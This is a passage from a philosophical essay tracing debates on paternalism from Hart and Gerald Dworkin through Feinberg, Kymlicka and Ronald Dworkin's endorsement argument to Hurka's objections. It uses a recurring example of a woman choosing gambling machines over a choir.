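His objection defeats the claim that compulsion never benefits the person compelled, but it does not address Mill's distrust of the governments that would do the compelling. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, a defence based on this distrust fails wherever officials can recognise the cases in which compulsion would help and act on them without causing harm that outweighs the good. Whether they can is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between helmet laws and compulsory worship. In their introduction to *Paternalism: Theory and Practice* (2013),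 Coons and Weber say the resulting charge, that utilitarianism cannot support an absolute ban on paternalism, is as famous as the ban itself.

### Hart's concession

Ninety years after Stephen, the liberal legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart conceded much of Stephen's point about human nature in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). Hart wrote the book partly against the judge Patrick Devlin, who held that the law could punish private sexual conduct to protect society's shared morality. Devlin pointed out that a killer has no defence if his victim asked to die, and thought the only explanation was that the law enforces a moral principle. Hart replied that the law might be protecting the victim against himself. He could therefore accept the rule about killing and still oppose laws against homosexual acts, which in his view only enforced morality.

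This reply commits Hart to some paternalism, so he has to disagree with Mill. He says that Mill's protests against restrictions on the sale of drugs now look "fantastic". He suggests that Mill's normal adult has "too much of the psychology of a middle-aged man" whose desires are fairly fixed and not easily stimulated by outside influences, and who knows what satisfies him and pursues it. Other people choose without thinking about the consequences, to satisfy a passing desire, or when their judgement is poor. They may act from an inner compulsion, or under pressure from others that is too subtle to prove in court.

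Hart lists defects in how people choose, not mistakes about what is worth choosing, so he gives little help to anyone who wants to move Nora to the choir. His remark about stimulated desires comes closest to helping, since the arcade's owner has good reason to stimulate Nora's.

His concession is also hard to limit. If people are poor judges of their interests in general, they may be poor judges of their moral interests too, and Devlin's allies could defend the laws Hart opposed by arguing that they save people from corruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this moral paternalism. Hart can resist this argument by denying that homosexual acts made anyone's life worse, but he would then be relying on a view about what is good for people as well as a view about how well they choose.

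### What rational people would agree to

Gerald Dworkin's essay brought these criticisms together. He first sets aside laws that only look paternalistic, such as a forty-hour limit on the working week, which may seem to protect workers from their own decisions. Each worker may want the limit but still gain by working longer while everyone else keeps to it. Workers then need compulsion to get something they all already recognise as good, so the law does not overrule their judgement.

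Dworkin divides the genuine cases into pure paternalism, such as a seat-belt law, which restricts only the people it protects, and impure paternalism, such as a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts other people too. He counts the cigarette ban as paternalism, rather than as a way to stop manufacturers from harming others, like a ban on pollution, because smokers could avoid the harm by not smoking, while a factory's neighbours cannot avoid breathing the air. He suspects that impure paternalism needs a stronger justification, since the manufacturers lose some of their liberty for someone else's good. The owner of Nora's arcade could likewise complain that a ban on his machines restricted him for his customers' good, and add that none of them had objected to the machines.

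Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The first rests on comparing the results of compulsion with the results of leaving people alone, and it supports "a presumption, not an absolute prohibition". The second is that being able to choose is good however unwise the choice, because someone who coerces an adult for her own good denies that she is an independent person. Dworkin thinks only the second argument explains why Mill was so uncompromising. He also thinks it permits more paternalism than Mill supposed, since a government that cares about people's ability to run their own lives may have to restrict some choices to preserve that ability.

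Dworkin bases his own test on consent. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he later begged for release, so they did him no wrong by ignoring him. Citizens rarely give such precise instructions, but they know that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or irrational. Dworkin argues that it would therefore be prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" by letting the legislature restrict them in certain kinds of case. He considers a paternalistic law acceptable if fully rational people would have agreed to that form of protection in advance.

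Dworkin thinks they would agree most readily when a decision is dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, as the decision to take an addictive drug may be. They would also want protection against decisions made in great distress. He doubts that they would accept a ban on suicide, but they might accept a waiting period, or even a board that had to talk to the person but could not refuse him. Smoking is more complicated because people smoke for different reasons. A smoker who does not know the risks needs information. One who wants to stop but lacks the willpower could welcome coercion as a means to his own goal. A third knows the facts but discounts them because the illness is decades away. In his case, Dworkin would allow the state some power to intervene if the danger is severe.

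The same rational people would know how much ignorance and ill will there is among lawmakers, and Dworkin cites the history of American drug legislation as an example. He therefore puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. He also requires them to use any method that achieves the same end without restricting liberty, even if it costs much more.

### Seat belts and gambling machines

Dworkin admits that he doesn't fasten his seat belt. He weighs the risk against the inconvenience much as other people do, and then ignores the result. A law requiring him to buckle up would make him act on his own judgement and barely burden him, so it easily passes his test.

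Dworkin also imagines a driver who knows the statistics and sincerely thinks that the nuisance of wearing a seat belt outweighs the danger. Dworkin considers this weighing irrational, provided that the man is otherwise ordinary and does not enjoy living dangerously. He predicts that the man's calculations will be inconsistent somewhere, and that after a serious accident the man would admit that the inconvenience "wasn't as bad as all that".

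Dworkin's prediction that the driver will regret his choice doesn't show that the choice was irrational. People who lose a sensible bet often wish they hadn't made it, and most drivers who leave their belts off on a given day will arrive safely and regret nothing. The inconsistency would be better evidence, but the driver's values may be consistent and merely strange. In that case, calling him irrational just means that he has the wrong values, and saying that fully rational people would accept the law just means that the law is a good one.

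This difficulty is sharper in Nora's case. Dworkin lists gambling laws among his examples of paternalism, and notes that people often defend them by saying that the poor are more likely to waste their money. But Nora can afford her losses, knows the odds and could stop tomorrow, so none of his reasons for insurance applies to her directly. They might still apply indirectly, because rational people who did not know whether they would become addicted to gambling might agree to a general ban, which would cover Nora too. Dworkin's rule about less restrictive methods would require the state to try something narrower first, such as letting gamblers bar themselves from arcades.

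Forcing Nora to sing in the choir is harder to justify. Dworkin thinks rational people would agree to promote goods such as health, which anyone needs to pursue any plan of life, but few plans require singing in a choir. A rational Nora would accept compulsory singing only if being rational included seeing that singing is better than gambling, which is what she and her critics disagree about.

### Arneson's defence of Mill

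In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Richard Arneson (1980) tried to rescue Mill's absolute ban on paternalism. He treated Dworkin's essay as a rejection of Mill's principle, and an early paper by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg as "a very severe hedging" of it. Feinberg had allowed the state to stop people from harming themselves when their conduct was substantially nonvoluntary, or to stop them temporarily to find out whether it was.

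Arneson distinguishes freedom from autonomy. Freedom is the opportunity to act on one's desires, whatever they are. Autonomy is a person's right to make her own voluntary choices in matters that concern only herself, and to take responsibility for the results. Paternalism can increase freedom, since a man whom the law stops from ruining his health will have more options later. But it always reduces autonomy, because someone else makes the decision.

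Hannikainen (2009), in *Autonomía, libertad y bienestar*, describes a thought experiment that Arneson uses to distinguish autonomy from freedom. Suppose society could fit everyone with a tiny robot that gently but coercively corrected them whenever they were about to reduce their own future freedom. Arneson argues that anyone who would refuse to force these robots on people must value autonomy above freedom. This doesn't quite follow, since people might also refuse because they dislike constant surveillance or distrust whoever programs the robots. But people would probably still object even if the robots kept their observations private and never made mistakes.

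Arneson objects that Dworkin protects only rational choice. Arneson thinks people also have a right to adopt plans that are less than fully rational, or that will leave them less able to choose rationally in future. Otherwise the state could ban tobacco and fried food on the grounds that they shorten life and so leave people less time to be free. Slavery contracts are awkward for him, because signing one is an exercise of autonomy that few people want the courts to uphold. He replies that only someone in a very weak bargaining position would sign, and that such people have reason to want a law voiding these contracts, because it strengthens their position. This justifies protecting desperate people, but not overruling someone who has other options and still wants to be a slave.

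His charge against strict tests of voluntariness is more damaging. If a choice counts as voluntary only when someone makes it calmly, with full information and after careful thought, most foolish choices will fail the test. Officials who promise never to overrule a voluntary choice will then be able to overrule nearly all foolish ones, which brings back the paternalism that the test was supposed to exclude. Arneson also denies that only deliberate choices are authentic, because an impulsive act may express a person's settled character or her idea of herself. If Nora first walked into the arcade on a whim, and likes being someone who acts on whims, then spending her evenings there is as much her own choice as joining the choir was for a friend who first listed the pros and cons.

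### Feinberg's personal sovereignty

Feinberg set out his mature position in *Harm to Self* (1986), part of a four-volume work on the moral limits of the criminal law. The most detailed criticism of it comes from Arneson, who by 2005 had changed his mind and become a leading opponent of anti-paternalism. His *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) quotes Feinberg's central claim that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg thinks that for this reason alone, the person must decide what to do with it where other people's interests are not directly involved.

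Feinberg calls this right personal sovereignty, by analogy with the sovereignty of nations. Unlike Mill's argument, it does not depend on results. Even an official who was certain, and correct, that singing would do Nora good would have no right to order her to sing. Feinberg holds that the harm people voluntarily risk is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition, so he does not weigh it against their autonomy. The same goes for harm that someone else causes with the person's consent, so the state could not ban the arcade's machines merely to protect willing customers like Nora.

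Feinberg applies the principle only to the criminal law, because it threatens people with prison and public condemnation. He lets governments tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, a purpose Mill would have rejected. Arneson finds it hard to understand why a person's own good can be a reason for a tax but no reason at all for a ban.

Sovereignty also protects only choices that are voluntary enough. Threats, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, strong emotion and lack of thought all make a choice less voluntary. A man who sprinkles poison on his dinner, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to poison himself, so others may stop him. A choice that risks grave and irreversible harm must be more voluntary than one that risks little. This sliding scale partly answers Arneson's charge from 1980, because Feinberg does not demand calm deliberation for every choice and insists that people can voluntarily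 choose unreasonable things. Nora's choice easily meets his standard, but the charge still applies when the stakes are high.

Feinberg judges a choice by how voluntary it is when the person makes it. Arneson illustrates this with young people who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, the decision belongs to the young, who may bind their older selves as people do when they run up debts. Someone who forces Nora to sing therefore cannot justify it by predicting, even correctly, that she will thank him in ten years.

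### Whether the right can be absolute

Russ Shafer-Landau also published objections to Feinberg in 2005, but Arneson's are enough to show how much Feinberg's argument depends on the word "sovereignty". Arneson now describes absolute anti-paternalism as "fanaticism". He argues that any right covers trivial matters as well as serious ones. The right not to be robbed, for example, extends to a spare shirt button. Similarly, a seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision both infringe the right against paternalism, but to very different degrees. Arneson sees no reason why the right should always take priority when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous.

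The best reply is that any intrusion violates sovereignty, however small or helpful. A country that sends one uninvited engineer across the border to mend its neighbour's dam still violates the neighbour's sovereignty. Similarly, a paternalist who points out how much good the choir would do Nora has not explained why he is entitled to make the decision for her.

This reply explains why Feinberg refuses to trade autonomy against a person's good, but it leaves him with a problem that Arneson identifies. Nations are entitled to mismanage their own affairs on the basis of false beliefs. If the Mexican government adopts a demonstrably false economic theory, the United States still may not send in troops. If personal sovereignty works like national sovereignty, it should protect ignorant and muddled choices too, and Feinberg has no grounds for asking whether they are voluntary enough. He says that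 a nonvoluntary choice is not really the person's own. That is convincing in the poison case, but less so for a reckless driver who takes pride in never thinking before he acts.

Arneson also doubts that so much should depend on whether a choice is voluntary. Under an absolute ban on paternalism, the state may stop someone from running a terrible risk if the choice falls just below the threshold for voluntariness, but must leave alone a person who meets the threshold and runs the same risk. Yet some people choose carefully and go from one disaster to the next, while others have excellent lives without ever thinking hard about a decision. People also differ, through no fault of their own, in how well they can choose, and Arneson thinks philosophers who forget this find an absolute ban more attractive than they should.

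Feinberg usually deals with apparent counterexamples by finding another reason for the law. Suppose the state makes walkers wear bright red in the hunting season. The law protects thoughtless people who have not noticed the danger, saves the public hospitals money and spares hunters the horror of having shot someone. Arneson removes these reasons by imagining that every walker knows the risk and carries insurance, and that the hunters feel no remorse. He still thinks the law is obviously sensible. Others may disagree, and the example is now so unrealistic that it is hard to know how far to trust anyone's reaction to it.

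In his *Comments* on Arneson's paper (2005), William Edmundson concedes that Arneson's proposals fit common intuitions about such cases, but objects that they require an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, on which what is good for her depends partly on an ideal and not only on what she wants. Edmundson considers this a drawback, though possibly one worth accepting. Feinberg avoids the concept because he thinks a person's good ultimately depends on what she wants for its own sake. On this view, if someone wants above all to count the blades of grass on courthouse lawns, that is his good. Arneson observes that this makes it easier to give the right priority over the good, since little seems to be lost when the right prevails over a good of that kind.

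More may be lost by leaving people alone if some lives are better than others whatever people want. Arneson accepts that a life spent following other people's orders would not be a good one, but he thinks that "a hard coercive shove away from the bad" can still improve anyone's life. Personal sovereignty gives no reason to deny this. A patient may have a right to refuse an operation even though she would live longer if the surgeon operated anyway. If Nora has the same kind of right over her evenings, the state must leave her at the machines, even though forcing her away might have given her a better life.

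Liberals could reply that respect for Nora's choices is part of what is good for her. But unless this part outweighs everything else, coercing her might still do her more good than harm. To show that coercion could not benefit her at all, liberals would need an argument about what makes a life good for the person living it, and they cannot get one from a right to be left alone.

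## Kymlicka and Ronald Dworkin on whether a good must be endorsed, 1989 to 2000

In 1989 Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, and Ronald Dworkin, an American who taught law and philosophy in Oxford and New York, published arguments of that kind. Both held that forcing Nora into a better activity would not give her a better life. If they are right, coercive paternalism defeats its own purpose, however good the activity is. The paternalist makes Nora sing only because singing is good for her. But singing is good for her only if she endorses it, and the law can make her attend rehearsals without making her endorse singing. Arneson could ask Feinberg why a right should always outweigh a very large benefit, but on their view compulsion would produce no benefit to weigh against the right.

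Locke made this kind of argument about worship but exempted money and medicine. Kymlicka and Dworkin apply it to everything that makes a life worth living. They also rely on the factual premise that force does not change Nora's opinion. Proast would have disputed this, but a critic can grant it and still think that singing does her some good, so the premise about endorsement needs the most support.

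### Kymlicka on leading a life from the inside

In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), Kymlicka starts from the claim that people have an essential interest in leading a life that is in fact good, which may not be the life they currently think good. He bases this on how people deliberate. A lawyer who lies awake wondering whether to become a nurse is afraid of making the wrong choice, as well as trying to predict which job she would enjoy. Her fear would make no sense if choosing a life made it the right one. Kymlicka therefore rejects the argument, which critics often attribute to liberals, that the state should leave people alone because nobody can say that one life is better than another.

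Kymlicka argues that Nora's opinion should decide the matter even if she is wrong about her evenings and officials know it, because a good life has two preconditions. People must lead their lives from the inside, by their own beliefs about what is valuable, and they must be free to question those beliefs and revise them when they meet better information or arguments. He repeated both preconditions in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995).

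Kymlicka illustrates the inside condition with prayer. Suppose prayer is valuable, but a woman believes it is a waste of time. The state can take her to church and make her go through the movements of prayer, but this does not improve her life. She is now doing something she considers pointless, which is roughly what the paternalist wanted to save her from. Her mistake gives other people a reason to argue with her, but on Kymlicka's view they can't improve her life by bypassing her judgement.

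Kymlicka cares about more than the absence of force because he thinks people must also be free to revise their beliefs. People who live by their own beliefs may still live badly if they never find out that the beliefs are false. They need schools, a free press and some acquaintance with other ways of living, and they need to be able to change course without punishment. This freedom to revise rules out indoctrination and censorship, but it gives less reason to object to compulsory choir practice. Nora has never sung in a choir, so a compulsory term of rehearsals would give her information she lacks, and she could drop singing afterwards if she still thought it worthless. Kymlicka has to rely on the inside condition to object to the rehearsals.

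That condition is easy to accept for prayer, where Locke found it obvious. It is less obvious for learning a language, or for a friendship that someone underrates. Kymlicka says little about why something's value to a person should depend on their believing in it. Dworkin, whom Kymlicka cites on this point, tries to explain it.

### Two kinds of interest

Dworkin's "Liberal Community" appeared in the *California Law Review* in 1989, three years after the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy. Dworkin asks whether a community may use the criminal law to enforce its views about how to live, and he treats paternalism as one of several arguments that it may. Because Hart had made a concession to paternalism, he had no quick answer to anyone who defended such laws as a way to protect homosexuals from a worse life. Dworkin did not believe their lives were worse, but he could answer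 that even if they were, such a law would do them no good.

Dworkin gave a fuller account in his Tanner Lectures, published in 1990 as "Foundations of Liberal Equality". Political theorists mostly ignored it, which the 1995 article *Dworkin on the Foundations of Liberal Equality* calls surprising for a major statement of 120 pages. Both of his accounts reached a wider audience in his book *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), though Clayton notes in *The Resources of Liberal Equality* (2000) that the book prints the lectures in a shortened form.

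Dworkin did not share Mill's general distrust of government. According to The New York Review of Books' review of *Sovereign Virtue*, he believed in substantial state intervention to make people more equal and denied that equality and liberty ever truly conflict. He could not base his case against paternalism on the incompetence of officials, because his own programme needed many competent ones.

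Dworkin begins by distinguishing two kinds of interest. A person's volitional interests are in having or doing what she happens to want. Her critical interests are in having or doing what she should want, and her life would be worse if she did not want it. Dworkin wants to sail well, but he does not think his life would be worse if he had never taken to sailing. He also wants to be close to his children, and he wants this because he thinks a life without it would be worse. People can be mistaken about their critical interests in a way that they cannot be mistaken about wanting to sail.

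The same distinction applies to paternalism. A seat-belt law usually serves a volitional interest, since most drivers already want to stay alive, and Dworkin has little objection to such laws. He objects to critical paternalism, which tries to give people better lives than the ones they now think good. A rule that moved Nora to the choir would be critical paternalism, because she already has the evenings she wants.

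The distinction also helps to explain Locke's exemption for medicine. A cure can keep someone alive and well to pursue whatever she values, even without her approval. Worship, friendship and music are supposed to be components of a good life rather than preparation for one. Dworkin's claim about endorsement concerns only such components, so it is not an objection to most safety laws.

### The additive and constitutive views

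Dworkin distinguishes the additive view from the constitutive view in the passage on critical paternalism in "Liberal Community". "Foundations of Liberal Equality" returns to the distinction and connects it with a general theory of the good life, on which the argument of the earlier essay does not depend.

On the additive view, a life with the right components is good whatever the person living it thinks of it, though her endorsement makes it better. On the constitutive view, no component adds value to her life unless she endorses it. Dworkin's example is a misanthrope whom many people love but who considers their love worthless. Their love improves his life on the additive view but does little or nothing for him on the constitutive view.

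The constitutive view, like the hybrid theories of well-being, does not treat endorsement as sufficient to make something good for a person, because Dworkin and Kymlicka both think people can endorse worthless things.

Suppose an evening in the choir is worth 6 and an evening at the machines is worth 1, and that on the additive view endorsement adds 4 to either. Nobody can measure the value of an evening this way, and these invented numbers are only meant to illustrate how the two views rank the options.

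| Nora's evening | Additive view | Constitutive view |
|---|---|---|
| Singing, which she endorses | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 |
| Singing under compulsion, which she does not endorse | 6 | 0 |
| Gambling, which she endorses | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| Gambling, which she has come to think worthless | 1 | 0 |

On both views, Nora's evening goes best if she sings and endorses singing, so her friends have a reason to try to persuade her. Forcing her to sing raises the value of her evening from 5 to 6 on the additive view, but lowers it from 1 to 0 on the constitutive view.

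The additive view does not always favour compulsion. If endorsement adds *e*, forced singing is better than endorsed gambling only when 6 is greater than 1 + *e*, so *e* must be less than 5. If endorsement added 6, Nora's gambling would be worth 7 and the paternalist would have to leave her alone. An additive theorist can therefore oppose most compulsion by holding that endorsement adds a great deal of value, but she has to compare the values in each case, and a valuable enough activity will always outweigh endorsement. On the constitutive view, forced singing would be worth 0 even if singing were worth 600 instead of 6.

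The table also shows a limit to the constitutive view. If gambling is worth nothing, Nora's endorsed gambling scores 0, and so does her forced singing. Forcing her to sing then neither raises nor lowers the value of how she spends the evening. To condemn it, a liberal has to appeal to something else, such as her resentment or the wrong of ordering her about. The argument establishes harm only when the person would otherwise be doing something that has some value and that she endorses. This will often be true, but not in every case that a paternalist would choose.

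### A good effect or a good performance

In the Tanner Lectures, Dworkin explains why endorsement has this power by considering what kind of value a good life has. He contrasts two models, which Metapsychology's review of *Dworkin and His Critics* summarises. On the impact model, the value of a life is how much better the world is because someone lived it. On the challenge model, a life has value in itself, as a performance.

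The impact model explains why people admire Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. It also fits the additive view. If a government had forced Fleming into the laboratory and he had thought bacteriology a waste of time, the penicillin would still have saved just as many patients. If his life was good because of its effects, his low opinion of the work would not have made his life any less good.

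Dworkin thinks this model leaves out much of what people take to be their critical interests. Someone may believe her life would be poorer if she never learned to play an instrument, even though her playing will not make the world better. The challenge model, which he takes from Aristotle, makes sense of that belief. People still admire a difficult dive after the last ripple has gone, and they admire climbers who reach the top of Everest even though they leave nothing useful there. Dworkin suggests that living well has the same kind of value, and consists in responding skilfully to the circumstances one has to live in.

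This model supports the constitutive view because a performance includes the performer's intentions. If the value of Nora's life is the value of her performance, then what she is trying to do matters. Dworkin observes that we do not credit a performer with a feature of the performance that she was struggling to avoid, or that she would not recognise as good even afterwards. A woman who sings only because of the fine, and thinks choral singing futile, is not aiming at whatever is good about it, so that good does not count as her success.

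One objection is that Nora might respond well to being conscripted. She might learn her part, keep her temper and sing in tune while thinking that the law is stupid and the music dull. If living well means responding skilfully to one's circumstances, and compulsory rehearsals are now among hers, she seems to be doing that. Dworkin can reply that her skill is in coping with the rehearsals, and that people who cope admirably with prison do not show that prison was good for them. The reply is fair, but it needs some account of which circumstances people ought to face.

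Dworkin's argument depends on a distinction that Clayton sets out in *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (2002). Some facts about a person's situation are limitations, which help or hinder her in living well, while others are parameters, which help to define what living well would be for her. Dworkin remarks that a life of courtly chivalry might have been very good in twelfth-century Bohemia but would not be in Brooklyn now. The Brooklyn knight's time and place are parameters, so living well for him means leading a different life, not overcoming obstacles to a chivalrous one.

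Some parameters are normative, meaning that they are circumstances people should have. One is a reasonable lifespan, since a person who dies very young has not faced the right challenge. Another is justice, since someone with an unfairly large share of resources also faces the wrong challenge. Dworkin therefore denies that injustice simply benefits the rich. But Clayton notes that Dworkin treats justice as a soft parameter, one whose absence damages a life without making it worthless, and cites Michelangelo, who did great work on the Medicis' money.

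Dworkin's challenge model needs support beyond its contrast with the impact model, because someone can reject both. An objective-list theorist can say that friendship is good for a person simply because she has it, whether or not it improves the world or displays any skill. Arneson, whose essay "Cracked Foundations of Liberal Equality" attacks Dworkin's theory at length, finds no appeal in the impact model either, according to Metapsychology. The best support for the challenge model is that it explains why people care how they come by their achievements, such as why a climber would want to climb to the summit rather than get there by helicopter.

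### Ethical integrity

The constitutive view concerns single components of a life, such as an activity or a relationship. Dworkin makes a related claim about a life as a whole, using the idea of ethical integrity. A person has ethical integrity when he lives from the conviction that his life is appropriate in its central features and that "no other life he might live would be a plainly better response" to his situation, rightly judged. Someone who believes he should be living quite differently lacks integrity, even if he is good at what he does.

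Dworkin gives integrity priority over other ingredients of a good life, holding that a life without it cannot be better for the person living it than a life with it. In terms of the table, no number of points for the quality of the activities can make up for a lack of integrity. This claim is stronger than the constitutive view requires. One could think that forced singing is worth 0 and still hold that a person who did magnificent work but was torn about her whole career had a better life than someone who did mediocre work and was satisfied with it.

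The priority of integrity is most persuasive against attempts to impose an entire way of life. If the state made an atheist live as a monk, he would spend every day in a life he thought wrong for him, and it is hard to see who that life would be good for. The argument is much weaker against small impositions. An order to attend the choir on Tuesdays would annoy Nora, but she could still believe that the central features of her life were right. Mill's argument from individuality had the same limit. To object to the choir order, the liberal has to return to the constitutive view and apply it just to singing.

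People can also lack integrity without any help from the state. Dworkin says that integrity fails when people live mechanically, with no sense of acting on convictions, and when they set their convictions aside to satisfy some more immediate desire. So it matters whether Nora believes that evenings at the machines are a good way to live or has never asked herself. *Liberalism and Paternalism*, a critique of Dworkin from 1994, objects that his argument concentrates on profound ethical convictions and overlooks how often people's convictions are fairly unreflective, and that the law inevitably helps to shape those convictions.

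The objection is partly right. If Nora has only drifted into the arcade, she may not endorse gambling in any sense that Dworkin could use. On the constitutive view, her gambling would then have no value, which weakens the claim that compulsion makes her worse off. But a person with no convictions about singing doesn't endorse that either, so the claim that compulsion makes her no better off still stands.

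Clayton distinguishes two senses in which Nora might identify the value in her life. She may identify *with* a life, accepting it as a good one for her, or she may identify its value for herself, by working out which goals and relationships are worth having and choosing them. A person can do the first without the second. Dworkin discusses a child whose parents force him to take piano lessons and who later agrees that the lessons made his life better. He came to identify with the piano, though he did not choose it. Dworkin attaches conditions to such endorsement, and these matter a good deal once critics propose coercing people in the expectation that they will later approve. Integrity and the constitutive view require only that people identify with their lives. Dworkin needs the stronger requirement, that people find life's value for themselves, to object to state interference that doesn't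 force anyone into anything.

### Options that others have removed in advance

The constitutive view does not rule out banning the machines. Suppose the arcade is closed and Nora, after trying a few things, takes up chess, which is worth 5 and which she endorses wholeheartedly. On the constitutive view, the value of her evenings has risen from 1 to 5, and nobody has made her do anything she thinks worthless. The ban might have disappointed her for a month, but a paternalist could have avoided even that by removing the machines before she was old enough to have heard of them.

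Dworkin considers this possibility in "Foundations of Liberal Equality". He imagines a society that protects people from bad lives by using education and similar devices to keep the bad options out of their sight and imagination, rather than by threatening them with prison. Its people would live by their own convictions and could have integrity. He objects that a challenge does not become more valuable to face because other people have narrowed and simplified it beforehand, whether or not those facing it know this has been done.

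For Dworkin, part of living well is judging which lives are worth living. People who never encounter the worthless ones have done less of that judging, so it is not to their credit that more of them end up with a worthwhile life. This is roughly like a multiple-choice exam in which the examiner crosses out some of the wrong answers beforehand. The marks will rise, but no candidate will have shown more knowledge.

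Dworkin rejects the argument that, because the purpose of choosing is to choose well, a wise government gives people better options if it raises the proportion who find a good life. He thinks this argument assumes what it needs to prove, because it describes a good life first and then treats people's circumstances as more or less efficient means of reaching it. On the challenge model, a good life is a good response to the right circumstances, so we have to know which circumstances are right before we can tell which lives are good. Anyone who wants to restrict what people may choose from therefore can't just say that people will live better that way, but needs an independent reason for thinking that they *should* decide in ignorance of the lives others disapprove of.

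Clayton quotes Dworkin making a similar point. A government that chose a conception of the good life and used it to decide who is worse off would "usurp the most important part of the challenge people face", which is identifying life's value for themselves.

This argument has the advantage of explaining why someone might object to a carefully managed upbringing that left a person contented, well occupied and entirely unforced. But it also has to account for the fact that other people always shape the options. Nora did not invent gambling machines, and if too few of her neighbours had liked them, no arcade would have opened. Dworkin has to answer with his theory of justice, under which people begin with fair shares and pay what their choices cost others. The options that result from everyone's spending are then part of the right challenge, even when they are few. An official who removes an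 option because he thinks it is a bad way to live changes the challenge for a different sort of reason. This distinction is coherent, although the two situations look alike to Nora, who has no arcade to use in either.

A deeper difficulty, Clayton argues, is that Dworkin himself ranks challenges. Dworkin thinks chess sets a more valuable challenge than noughts and crosses, and that, other things being equal, a challenge is better if it gives people the chance of "a more exciting, diverse, complex, and creative life". But if some challenges are better than others, a perfectionist can accept the whole model and propose that the state give everyone access to the better ones. Treating justice as a parameter does not prevent this. Even if goods benefit people only under a just distribution, we can still ask which goods would benefit them if everyone had equal access to those goods, and "education"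 or "art" is a sensible answer.

Clayton directs this argument mainly at Dworkin's theory of distribution, and uses it to defend subsidies, which add to people's opportunities. It gives less support to removing options. A world with chess is richer than a world with only noughts and crosses, but banning noughts and crosses does not make chess richer. But the argument does weaken Dworkin's charge that his opponents beg the question, because it shows that we can know something about which lives are good before settling which circumstances are right.

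The model also requires weighing a gain against a possible loss. Dworkin accepts that the quality of a person's projects contributes to the success of her life, so Nora gains something by playing chess instead of the machines. She may also lose something because officials removed the machines. If identifying life's value is the most important part of the challenge, as Dworkin says, the loss may well be greater than the gain. But that is a matter of judgement, so the case against narrowing the options is less conclusive than the case against forced singing, which brings no gain on the constitutive view.

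### What depends on the challenge model

Much of Dworkin's argument would still hold if the challenge model were false. The distinction between volitional and critical interests requires only that people can be wrong about how to live. Kymlicka reaches the endorsement constraint without mentioning performances or parameters. In "Liberal Community", Dworkin gives two reasons for the constitutive view that do not mention them either. He argues that the additive view cannot explain why a good life is good *for* the person who lives it, rather than a good thing for the world to contain. He also finds it implausible that someone could have a better life by going against her deepest ethical convictions than by living at peace with them.

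Neither reason is decisive. An additive theorist can say that friendship is good for the misanthrope because it is his friendship and part of his life. And a life against one's deepest convictions is an extreme case. It supports the claim that endorsement matters very much to the central parts of a life, which the additive view can accommodate by making *e* large. It does not show that every unendorsed good is worth 0. The challenge model, if true, would support that stronger claim, because it gives a general reason why goods that a person does not aim at fail to count as hers. The self-defeat argument can be made without the challenge model, but it then has to rest on intuitions about cases, and critics soon produced cases of their own.

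The argument about narrowed options depends on the challenge model. It needs the claims that finding out what is valuable is part of what makes a life good, and that the right circumstances come before the good life in the order of explanation. Both claims come from the challenge model, and the constitutive view supplies neither. Ethical integrity depends only partly on the model. Dworkin defines it in the model's vocabulary of responses and parameters, but one could restate its central idea, that people should be able to believe in the lives they lead, in words a hedonist would understand.

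How much the argument relies on the challenge model also matters politically. Rawls wanted liberal principles to be acceptable to citizens who disagree about the good life, so he avoided relying on any disputed account of it. Dworkin instead derived his liberalism from ethics. He thought he could do this without favouring anyone's way of life because the challenge model is abstract. It concerns what it means for a life to go well, and leaves open whether a good life is a religious one. But many people would still reject it. For example, a believer who thinks that baptism benefits an infant, who cannot endorse anything, disagrees with Dworkin about what it means for a life to go well, as well as about whether a good life is religious.

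By 2000 Dworkin had stopped relying on the model for his political conclusions. As both of Clayton's articles report, *Sovereign Virtue* denies that liberal equality depends on it and offers a less controversial basis, which Dworkin calls ethical individualism. Its two principles are that it is objectively and equally important that every human life succeed, and that each person has a special responsibility for the success of her own.

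More people can accept these principles, but they support a different objection to paternalism. If Nora has the special responsibility for her life, officials who force her to sing take over a decision that belongs to her, whether or not the singing improves her evenings. This objection is much closer to Feinberg's appeal to sovereignty than to the claim that compulsion defeats itself, and Dworkin later developed it into a right to ethical independence. It gives Nora grounds for complaint even if the additive view is correct, but it can't show that she would gain nothing from the choir.

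## The case that unendorsed goods can still benefit, 1995 to 2021

Dworkin and Kymlicka relied on the constitutive view, on which a good does not benefit someone who does not endorse it. In "Indirect Perfectionism" (1995), the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that this view is false, and that even if it were true it would not rule out state bans on bad activities. Richard Arneson, Steven Wall and T. M. Wilkinson added objections over the next ten years. Some of these objections are to the claim that endorsement is necessary, and others are to how much liberals can conclude from that claim even if it is true.

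### Disowned masterpieces

Hurka distinguishes a strong claim about endorsement, which matches the constitutive view, from a weak claim, which matches the additive view. Sládeček reports that Hurka thinks Kymlicka really holds the weak claim, and that only the strong claim supports state neutrality, because under the weak claim a valuable enough activity can outweigh a lack of endorsement. Hurka considers the strong claim absurd.

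Artists who disowned great work are the obvious counterexamples. Sládeček mentions Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who were dissatisfied with work that other people rank very highly. Their low opinion did not make the work worthless. The strong claim also seems to imply that second-rate work is worth more than a masterpiece if only the second-rate work is admired by its maker.

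Defenders of the strong claim can reply that Kafka endorsed writing as an activity and rejected only what he had written. They can also reply that a novel can be great without having made its author's life better *for him*.

Arneson devised an example in 1999 that avoids the first reply and tries to answer the second. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) describes it in detail. Samantha has written an excellent poem, but she denies that it has any value or improves her life, because she has unthinkingly accepted "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory". Arneson holds that the poem makes her life better anyway, though she would be better off still if she could take pride in it. He answers anyone who says that the poem is only an impersonal achievement by comparing two lives that are alike except that one contains excellent poetry. He expects most people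 to judge that life better for the person living it, even if she sees no value in the poetry.

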